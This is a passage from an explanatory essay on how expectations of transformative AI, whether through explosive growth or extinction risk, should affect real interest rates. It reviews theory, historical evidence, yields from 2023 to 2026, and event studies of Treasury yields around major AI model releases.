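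These results depend heavily on the assumption of 30% growth. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and typically expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. With γ at 1, beliefs like theirs would raise the 30-year yield by about a tenth of a point. Pessimism about ordinary growth matters less. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the rise under the 45% timeline was still 2.1 points.

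### Prosperity and extinction move rates the same way

In the same model, raising the probability that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be nearly 14 times richer and, with γ at 1, would value an extra dollar about a fourteenth as much as they do today, which is not very different from the zero value it would have if they were dead. A real rate of 6% would therefore show that investors expected something extraordinary, but it would hardly help anyone judge whether they expected it to be good or bad.

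Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, takes up the separate problem of how people should weigh these outcomes against each other. In *The AI Dilemma*, he asks when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short blog account of his work, gives an example in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Over 40 years, incomes would rise about 50-fold, and the cumulative risk of catastrophe would reach roughly one in three. Jones's models suggest that people might accept this gamble.

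Whether people would accept a risk of death in exchange for much higher income depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Suppose they value a year of life at six times what they spend in it, so that a year at today's income scores 6. With γ at 1, a year at 50 times today's income scores about 9.9. They would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 39% to get that income, because 61% of 9.9 is about 6. With γ at 2, a year can never score more than 7, however rich they become, so they would accept a risk of at most about 14%. Using a more detailed model, Growiec and Prettner similarly find that a planner acting for humanity would spend a great deal to reduce extinction risk and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, unless the value of extra consumption in any one year has no upper limit.

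People with a γ of 2 would accept much less danger to get an AI boom than people with a γ of 1, but their real interest rates would rise twice as much for each extra percentage point of growth they expected. A sharp rise in real rates would therefore not be evidence that investors thought AI was worth the risk.

### Why extinction risk does not change what people buy

A person who has decided how much to save still has to choose what to buy with it. The expected benefit of putting one more dollar into asset i is

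(1 − δ) × e^(−ρ) × E[u′(C₁) × Rᵢ]

where u′(C₁) is the value of one more dollar next year, Rᵢ is what a dollar in the asset grows to, and E is again the average over futures with survivors. If this benefit were higher for shares than for bonds, she could do better by moving money into shares. In her best portfolio it must be equal for every asset she holds. But (1 − δ) appears on both sides of that equation, so it cancels. A higher chance of extinction reduces the benefit of every asset by the same proportion and gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

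Suppose a man has $90,000 and no other income, and will spend part of it now and the rest later. He is not impatient, and his γ is 1. He can buy a bond that returns 2%, or shares that are equally likely to gain 30% or lose 20%. If he sees no risk of extinction, he saves $45,000 and puts about half of his savings in shares. If he sees a 50% chance of extinction before he can spend his savings, he saves only $30,000 but still puts about half of it in shares. You therefore couldn't tell from the split between bonds and shares that he had come to fear extinction.

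Extinction differs from the rare disasters that economists use to explain why shares earn more than bonds. Those disasters ruin shareholders and leave bondholders relatively well off, so people demand a higher return on shares. As Chow and colleagues point out, extinction sets the return on both to −100%.

Andrews and Farboodi's result about relative prices, mentioned in the first section, follows in the same way. An asset's price equals the chance that money will still have value on the payment date, times the average of the payoff multiplied by the stochastic discount factor in the futures where it does. When two assets pay on the same date, that chance is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio of their prices. Andrews and Farboodi apply this to an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature together. If the ratio of their prices changes, a change in the probability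 of extinction cannot fully explain it.

Payment dates have to match when comparing how extinction risk affects different assets, because a constant 1% yearly chance of extinction cuts the value of a payment due in 30 years by 26%, but that of a payment due next year by only 1%. An investor who expects others to soon become much more afraid of extinction has a good reason to avoid long bonds, because that fear would lower their prices while everyone is still alive. News about AI can also change what investors expect if people survive. An AI system powerful enough to kill everyone might be extremely profitable if it does not, so investors might buy AI shares.

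Share prices are also a poor guide to expected growth. A share whose dividend grows at a rate g forever is worth the dividend divided by r − g, where r is the interest rate investors use to discount dividends. Faster growth raises the dividends but also raises r, so the share price falls relative to the current dividend if γ is above 1 and rises if γ is below 1. Suppose impatience is 3% and growth rises from 2% to 3%. With γ at 2, the interest rate rises from 7% to 9%, and the share price falls from 20 to about 17 times the dividend. With γ at 0.5, the interest rate rises only from 4% to 4.5%, and the share price rises from 50 to about 67 times the dividend. (One sentence in the 2023 paper reverses this condition, but the numerical example after it is correct.) Chow and colleagues add that governments might nationalise a company with transformative AI, that the company might have promised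 to give away its profits, and that it might not be listed on a stock exchange.

### Growth that leaves interest rates alone

The growth half of the argument requires that people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. This might not hold if people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else. If AI made everybody ten times richer, nobody would feel better off or have a reason to save less in advance.

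New products could have a similar effect. Someone who already has all the food and clothes he wants may put little value on another dollar, until a company invents a treatment that reverses ageing. He might then want money in 2050 at least as much as he wants it today. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but note that extinction risk would raise interest rates in either case. If the exceptions are important, low rates are better evidence that investors don't expect extinction than that they don't expect a boom.

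Chow and colleagues argue that even if only a small elite became very rich, its members' wish to spend early would still largely determine the interest rate, because investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. That doubt seems hasty, since if machines replaced all workers, the economy could grow enormously while nobody earned wages. Predictions also depend heavily on a model's details. Interest rates rise well before AI arrives in the economist Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), but the safe rate falls to near zero in his later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

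Beliefs about AI also affect interest rates only if people act on them. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the 2023 post, argues that an investor who expects either doom or abundance will spend more instead of betting on interest rates, because the winnings would be useless to her in both cases. One person's spending has no effect on world capital markets, and the essay suggests that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved. Large bond traders could move rates even if not all households were so far-sighted, but they would need to expect a profit they could enjoy before the world changed.

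### A disaster that people survive

The formula uses a bell curve for bad luck, which leaves out rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves consumption, and the government still repays its bonds in full. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much after the disaster as it would be without one. The average value of a dollar next year is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 times what it would be without the danger. People will therefore pay 3% more for a one-year bond, which lowers the real interest rate by about 3 percentage points.

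A 1% yearly chance of extinction has the opposite effect and raises the rate by about 1 percentage point. The disaster changes the rate much more because it adds futures in which money is extremely scarce, while extinction only removes futures in which a dollar would have had its ordinary value.

The size of the fall depends very strongly on how bad the disaster is and on γ. For a 1% yearly chance, the real rate falls by these amounts, in percentage points:

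| Fall in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

The effect on interest rates also depends on whether the bond pays. If the government could repay only half of what it owed after a disaster that halved consumption, the rate would fall by 1 percentage point instead of 3 (with γ at 2). If it repaid a quarter, the rate would not fall at all, because each dollar would be worth four times as much to the bondholder, making a quarter of the payment worth the same as full payment in normal times. An AI disaster might reduce the real value of repayment by destroying the payment system or causing runaway inflation, though inflation-linked bonds would offer some protection against inflation.

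Now suppose that investors fear both outcomes, and see a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a 0.33% yearly chance of a disaster that halves consumption. With γ at 2, the average value of a dollar next year is

0.9867 × 1 + 0.0033 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 1

The real interest rate is exactly what it would be if investors feared nothing, even though they think everyone has about a one in four chance of dying within 30 years. Other prices might reveal their fears. The risk of a survivable disaster should make shares cheaper relative to bonds that pay on the same date, whereas extinction risk cancels out of that comparison.

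The median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey covers both extinction and outcomes that people might survive. Suppose investors shared that estimate, expected the event within 30 years, and had a γ of 2. If the whole 10% were extinction risk, the 30-year real yield would rise by about 0.35 percentage points. If a quarter of it were instead the risk of a disaster that halved consumption, the yield would not change. If half were that kind of risk, the yield would fall by about 0.3 points.

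## What long-term interest rates and past fears of catastrophe show

In theory, real interest rates should rise when people expect to become much richer or to die soon. Inflation-linked bonds have traded for long enough to allow a rough test of the prediction about growth. The prediction about death is harder to test because investors have never traded through a period when most of them thought extinction was likely, so economists have relied on evidence from diseases and the Cold War.

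### Growth and real yields

Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, using data from the UK since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the US since 1999. Higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth. The US 10-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, for which their fitted line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. The British yield was −0.2%, for which it predicts 0.7%. On this line, a yield one percentage point higher goes with growth about one percentage point faster, roughly as the formula in the previous section implies if γ (people's aversion to uneven consumption) is 1.

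This comparison contains much less information than the number of points on the graph suggests. By the end of 2022, only four year-end US yields could be compared with growth over the following 20 years, and all four of those periods include 2003 to 2019. Rich countries' populations also aged over these decades, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge such problems and did no formal tests on the graph.

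For a larger sample, Chow and colleagues turned to Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly asks professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Its surveys cover 89 countries. The three researchers measured real yields in two ways: directly from inflation-linked bonds and, for a much larger group of countries, by subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation from the ordinary 10-year yield. They then estimated how much the real yield rises, in percentage points, for each extra point of expected growth. The ranges below cover two measures of growth, consumption and total output:

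| What they compared | Inflation-linked yields | Ordinary yields minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and the average for the changes is 0.53, which is γ in the simplest version of the theory. If growth jumped from 2% to 30%, the real rate would rise by about 15 percentage points with a γ of 0.53 and 28 points with a γ of 1, and either increase would be easy to see.

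But this extrapolates far beyond the data. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. A 28-point jump is more than 50 times larger than any change they kept. Growth expectations also accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real yields.

Their correction for default risk also looks too large. They subtract the whole yearly probability of default from the yield, even though they assume bondholders would get 60% of their money back. This may be why their estimates give a country with no expected growth a real rate of about −2%. They report that the results remained significant and in the same direction with a simpler correction that subtracted only the price of insurance against default.

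None of this shows that expected growth causes higher rates. Chow and colleagues wanted to test this using news of valuable patents, which should make people expect faster growth but is unlikely to be a response to interest rates. They state in their November 2023 draft that patents raise both growth and real rates, but the estimates are missing and marked "In progress". The abstract of a December 2024 version, which appears in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), claims that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. It cites the cross-country data and does not mention patents.

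Other economists have found little or no link between growth and real interest rates. In 2019, Lunsford and West did not find higher real rates when productivity grew faster in US data going back to 1890. Borio and colleagues studied 19 countries since 1870 and found only a tenuous connection between real rates and the usual explanations for them, including growth. Schmelzing estimated that real rates declined steadily over several centuries, although growth sped up greatly in that time.

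Chow and colleagues blame the way these studies measure real rates. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to guess what inflation people expected, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, US prices were 3.7% higher than a year before, but inflation was falling fast and professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A bond that yielded 5% would have had a real yield of 1.3% using past inflation and 2.3% using the forecast. Governments could also default on old bonds. Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared they would not be repaid. Studies of short periods can also find a negative link because central banks slow the economy when they raise rates.

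These are good reasons to distrust the older data, but inflation-linked bonds cover only the last few decades. Borio and colleagues also found some of the expected relationships over roughly the last 30 years of their sample, but these disappeared when they looked further back. The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether recent decades are typical, which more data from the same decades can't resolve.

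### Saving under threat of death

Most of the evidence on danger comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues collected these studies:

- Baranov and Kohler used differences in when and where a new AIDS therapy reached people in Malawi. Where life expectancy rose, people saved more and spent more on education.
- Ciancio and colleagues, also in Malawi, gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival. They then invested more in farming and livestock.
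- Oster and colleagues studied carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, who can expect to live to about 60. Those who learned of it early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied a sudden fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. Each extra year of life expectancy led to about 3% more years of education.
- Heimer and colleagues found that Americans who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even allowing for differences in income and attitudes to risk.

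So people seem to invest less in a future they may not see. Extinction might affect saving more strongly than illness does, because a dying parent can still save for her children. But a genetic test is far more definite than a forecast about AI. These studies also don't measure interest rates, which barely respond to the savings of a few thousand people.

The Cold War is the closest precedent for a danger that everybody shared. The economist Joel Slemrod compared the US saving rate over time with opinion polls about nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. He also compared saving in 19 rich countries in the 1980s. He and Bruce Russett analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans.

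Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the results. Their 2023 post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less, but their later paper says that fear was associated with *higher* saving in the two American comparisons and with lower saving only across countries. The post is probably right, since Russett and Slemrod titled their article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The Doomsday Clock may have caused the confusion, because a higher reading (more minutes to midnight) means less danger.

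Even if fearful people did save less, this would be weak evidence about how fear of extinction affects saving. Saving rates differ between 19 countries for many reasons, such as pensions and taxes. People might also save less because they think a nuclear war would destroy their savings, even if they survived it. Chow and colleagues searched for research on real interest rates and existential risk and found "essentially zero existing empirical evidence".

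Finer found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, share prices fell further for US companies whose headquarters were more exposed to missiles launched from Cuba. Finer measured this exposure using intelligence assessments that were secret at the time. Burdekin and Siklos compared daily share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico during the crisis and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war.

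That conclusion is better supported for a limited war than for the end of the world. Selling shares would have helped an investor who feared total destruction only if he could spend the money before the missiles arrived. The differences between companies must reflect fear of an attack that some of them would survive, because their locations would not have mattered in an attack that destroyed everything.

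One objection to the theory is that people who say they expect doom don't usually borrow heavily and spend the money. Some would defend this restraint as rational, arguing that nothing people do will matter in the futures where everyone dies, so they should plan for the futures where they survive and debt would be a burden. That reasoning works for choosing between shares and bonds, but not for choosing between spending now and spending later, because a holiday this summer is enjoyable whatever happens next year.

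The objection is much stronger, though, as a description of how people behave. Banks limit how much anyone can borrow without income or collateral, and saving for retirement is often automatic. The evidence that people respond to danger is also strongest for personal, definite dangers like Huntington's disease and weakest for vague, shared ones, which AI risk more closely resembles.

### The inference of 2023

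When Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023, real yields had already risen a long way from their lows. The US 30-year real yield averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, which meant that a buyer who held it to maturity would get back only about 30% of the purchasing power they had invested. Anyone who expected either extinction or great wealth well before 2071 would have had little reason to buy it.

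Because yields were this low, the three researchers concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the bond market was wrong. If the market was wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates, and Chow and colleagues guessed that mispriced US Treasuries alone left at least $1 trillion to be made. They thought market efficiency was a reasonable starting assumption. They called their argument the best outside evidence on AI timelines, but said it was only one of several models people should consider.

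The argument is strong against the idea that investors were confident of very short timelines. In the researchers' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, and no rise close to that size had happened. The argument is much weaker against the idea that investors thought transformative AI moderately likely. With no prospect of transformative AI, the same model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022. Whatever kept the actual rate so low could also have hidden the 1.1 points that a 20% chance by 2043 would add.

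There are also more than two possibilities, since investors might have expected very capable AI to add little to growth, or feared survivable disasters as well as extinction.

### Real yields from 2023 to 2026

Real yields have since risen considerably. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the yield at the August auction was the highest for that maturity since October 2001. The 10-year figure for September is from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

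| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| March 2026 | 1.90% | 2.62% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.97% |
| September 2026 | 2.64% | – |

The March 10-year and August 30-year yields are auction results, and the other 2026 figures are monthly averages.

Someone who followed the advice to bet on higher rates would have done well. An inflation-linked bond that promised a single payment in 30 years, bought at a yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, had lost about a quarter of its real value by August 2026. Someone who bet against that bond may still have been wrong about why rates would rise.

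The level of these yields and their rise since 2022 can support opposite conclusions. Chow and colleagues' model gives a rate of 2.8% without any transformative AI, so a 30-year yield of 2.97% looks ordinary. The yield was higher, at 3.465%, in October 2001, when very few investors can have been thinking about transformative AI. But if AI caused all of the rise from 2022 to August, the bond arithmetic in the previous section implies that investors had come to see about an 8% chance of extinction or explosive growth within ten years, and about a one in three chance within thirty. The implied chances could be even higher, since other forces, such as an ageing population, may have been pulling rates down.

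Comparing maturities provides a little more information. If investors had come to expect transformative AI within ten years, the 10-year yield should have risen most. By August 2026 it had risen by 0.8 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 1.4. The two yields imply a real rate of about 3.3% for 2036 to 2056, roughly double the rate implied at the end of 2022 for the equivalent period. If AI explains this, investors mostly expect it to transform the economy after 2036. But they may equally be demanding a higher term premium, the extra return for the risk of holding a long bond.

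During 2026 itself, the 10-year yield rose faster. Tipswatch attributes the year's rise mostly to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* notes a big jump in TIPS yields after the war between the US and Iran began. TIPS compensate their owners for inflation, so their yields probably rose because investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight inflation with higher interest rates. If short-term real rates are two percentage points higher for three years, the 10-year real yield should rise by about 0.6 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.2.

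Higher expected inflation by itself would widen the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields. At May's 10-year TIPS auction, this gap was 2.43 percentage points, the highest at such an auction since September 2022, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.169% to soft demand* (2026). But real yields kept climbing afterwards. DoubleLine's *The parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) points out that the ordinary 30-year yield closely followed the real one, rising to 5.27%, then its highest level since 2007.

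Government deficits are another possible explanation, because the Treasury has to offer higher yields to sell more bonds. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to measure how deficits affect the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. They estimated the natural rate from bond prices with four models that remove the term premium. It rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points between its lows in 2020–21 and September 2025, depending on the model.

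Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, such as election results and official cost estimates. These changes accounted for about a fifth of the rise, too little to distinguish from chance. The ordinary 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.65 points over the same days, though that could also be chance. If the difference is real, deficits may raise long-term yields mainly through the term premium. The method could miss gradual changes of opinion that aren't tied to a particular announcement.

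AI companies are borrowing heavily too. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI infrastructure will reach $7.6 trillion over five years, and argues that this spending may affect bonds more than the oil shock does. Companies building data centres compete with the government and other borrowers for savings, which pushes up real rates. This can happen even if lenders don't believe in transformative AI, because they only need to expect repayment. The effect could disappear if the investment succeeded quickly and companies no longer needed to borrow.

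Expectations of faster growth could also affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2026 that AI would raise demand for capital, and that households might save less because they expected higher wages. He has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to cut costs and hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower. Halperin, one of the three researchers behind the 2023 argument, did not see a boom in bond prices as of March 2026. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

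Many combinations of these influences could produce a real yield of 2.64%. If economists knew exactly how much deficits, the war and data centres had added, they could attribute the remainder to beliefs about AI, but published estimates of the deficit effect alone vary widely. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a survey in which a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises long-run real yields by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. An earlier study by Laubach put the figure at about 0.25. Christensen and Rudebusch also examined the days around AI model releases and found that the natural rate had fallen, so most of its rise since 2020 remains unexplained.

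## Bond yields around AI model releases

Deficits, wars and central banks all affect real yields, so their level alone is weak evidence of what investors think of AI. An event study instead compares price changes around a set of dates with price changes at other times. Other news can move yields around any one AI model release, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many releases. If yields still tend to move in one direction around the releases, AI may be the reason.

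Andrews and Farboodi apply this method mainly to government bonds because, unlike share prices, bond prices do not depend directly on AI companies' profits. Bond prices are therefore better evidence of how much investors value future money, which beliefs about a boom or extinction should affect.

### Yields fell, so bond prices rose

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates, from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. On each date, at least one of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released a major update to its main series of models. The study includes these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Andrews and Farboodi assume that a release tells investors about the pace of AI progress as well as about one product.

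The longer comparison runs from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. For a bond that makes a single payment at maturity, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 3% if the bond matures in 30 years and by about 1% if it matures in ten.

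Bond prices rose as yields fell, which means investors were willing to pay more for money in the distant future. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly states that prices fell too, which would have fitted the theory that people save less when they expect a boom or extinction. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might be rising, and that he found the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

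The windows overlap a great deal. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the period, and 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. The main results therefore come from a regression that assumes the effects of neighbouring releases add up. For example, 6 August 2025 was the day after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and the day before the release of GPT-5. The regression treats the change in yields that day as the sum of the typical effect one day after a release, the typical effect one day before a release, the effects of any other releases within 30 trading days, and noise. Adding up the typical daily effects gives the total change over a window.

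### How surprising the falls are

Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated how often falls like these would occur by chance. In a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with 30 randomly chosen trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and measured how yields had moved around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. If very few of these random sets produce a fall as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

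The permutation test assumes that a company was equally likely to release its model on any trading day of the year. That is doubtful, because releases come in clusters. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025, perhaps partly in response to each other. A chance fall in yields during such a week would be counted three times. Random dates rarely cluster this way, so the test may make the result look more certain than it is.

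The time-shift test accounts for clusters of releases by keeping the real gaps between them. It shifts all the release dates together through the yield data, one trading day at a time, by up to 199 days in either direction. This assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. Because the test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025.

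Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is below 0.10. Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve bonds (seven ordinary Treasuries and five TIPS), so one could easily look significant by luck. To account for this, they corrected the p-values reported here by comparing the most extreme of the twelve real results with the most extreme of the twelve in each fake set. A release is "faster" if forecasters expected advanced AI sooner after it than before, and "slower" if they expected it later.

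| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is fairly weak. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and neither result for the longer window is significant, even though the average fall lasts about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi recommend doubling the smaller p-value if a single figure is wanted for each test, because they tried two windows. This gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

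### Good and bad news about AI progress

An AI release can impress or disappoint people. To tell which happened, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a site where users predict when a single AI system will pass a difficult Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The median date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13.

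Yields fell around the 17 faster releases and did not change significantly around the 13 slower ones. The fall around the faster releases passes three of the four corrected tests in the table, which is much stronger evidence than the result for all releases together.

One group's result can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the groups don't really differ, especially if both are small. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ranked all 30 releases, once by the change in the forecast and once by the change in yields, and compared the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS and the shorter window, the correlation was 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1 (corrected p = 0.003), so larger moves toward an earlier forecast date tended to come with larger falls in yields. With the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22 (corrected p = 0.441).

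The short-window result is impressive, but the ranking test treats the 30 releases as independent observations. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so their windows contain almost the same changes in yields and forecasts. Several other pairs are equally close, which leaves well below 30 independent observations.

It is also odd that yields did not rise around the slower releases. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should presumably raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news overall. Metaculus users' estimate of the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. But that estimate had already passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so this explanation is difficult to check for most of the releases.

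### Shares, corporate bonds and default insurance

Around the releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price moved much as they did around random dates, except for short periods early in the window. This was true of both faster and slower releases. Nvidia's shares rose strongly over these years, so a gain after a release is informative only if it is larger than usual. Shareholders may still have reacted to the releases, because higher expected profits and a change in the value of future money could have offset each other.

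Yields on the bonds of financially strong companies fell around the faster releases, as Treasury yields did. Corporate spreads (the extra yield companies pay over the government) narrowed slightly but not significantly around those releases, and widened significantly around slower ones. Lenders may have worried more about companies' debts when AI progress disappointed them, although Treasury yields showed no matching change.

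Andrews and Farboodi also examined the price of insurance against a US government default within five years. If good news about AI had convinced investors that the government was more likely to repay its debts, the price should have fallen. It stayed mostly within its normal range, with some significant movements early in the window around faster releases.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these tests are closed, meaning their developers don't release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Treasury yields fell around the closed releases, as in the original study, but rose around the open ones. The table gives his estimates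 of the total change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, with p-values in brackets.

| Maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) |

When Björkegren combined all the releases, the effect on yields was close to zero. This is some evidence against the idea that AI progress in general lowers yields, because open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release.

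Investors may care about who benefits from AI, and open models could spread the gains more widely. Open models could also lead more companies to borrow to develop their own systems, which would push yields up. Björkegren mentions both possibilities but has no direct evidence for either. He found no consistent difference between stronger and weaker models, or between open models from Chinese and other developers.

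He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, the split that gives Andrews and Farboodi their clearest results. The two studies cover different sets of releases, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open-weight, yields still fell around releases that brought the date closer, but the result became less statistically significant.

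The fall in yields around closed-model releases is better established than the rise around open ones. In some of Björkegren's checks, including one that allowed for other economic news, he could not clearly distinguish the rise from the general trend. The timing of releases also makes the two effects hard to separate. OpenAI released the closed model o1 on 5 December 2024 and Meta released the open model Llama 3.3 the next day, so that pair provides almost no information about which kind of model moves yields. Andrews and Farboodi had already studied most of Björkegren's closed releases, so his results for those releases are more a check on their calculations than a new test.

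### Early falls, other news and choices of dates

On average, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi note that some outsiders see models early, such as the evaluation organisation METR, which received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But it is hard to believe that a few testers could move one of the most liquid markets in the world two or three weeks in advance, and Treasury trading volume was not unusual around the releases. According to Björkegren, bettors on a prediction market raised the odds of OpenAI releasing GPT-5 in the week it did only about four days before the release, though information about how good the model would be had been trickling out for months. Leaks could explain part of the early fall in yields, as could some other cause that happened to lower yields shortly before several releases.

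Other news certainly affected some of the windows. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi tried several ways of ruling out such coincidences:

- They left out every possible set of one, two or three dates. The fall around faster releases remained similar without any single date. It also survived the loss of two or three, but for some combinations it was no longer significant.
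- They allowed for surprises in economic data, expected volatility in the stock market, and the tone of economic news. The fall remained significant at longer maturities.
- They drew their fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and the days when the government publishes data on inflation, jobs or retail sales. The real falls still stood out at long maturities.
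- They looked separately at the period to the end of 2023, at 2024 and at 2025. Yields fell around faster releases in all three, but each period has few releases and the estimates are imprecise.

These checks make it unlikely that one bank failure or a habit of releasing models near Fed meetings produced the whole result. They can't rule out several unrelated coincidences, because a window of 30 trading days on each side of a release covers about three months, and a lot happens in that time besides AI.

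The study has also changed a lot between versions. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, first reported the fall in yields in July 2025. In September 2025, they used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek and looked mainly at the median change. The 2026 version drops DeepSeek from the main list and adds the releases of 2025. It also moves some dates by weeks or months. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moves from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and the September 2024 preview of o1 replaces the December version. These choices are defensible, and the direction of the main result stayed the same. But economists who can choose the companies, the dates, the length of the window and the forecasting question have many chances to find a pattern, even if they are careful and honest.

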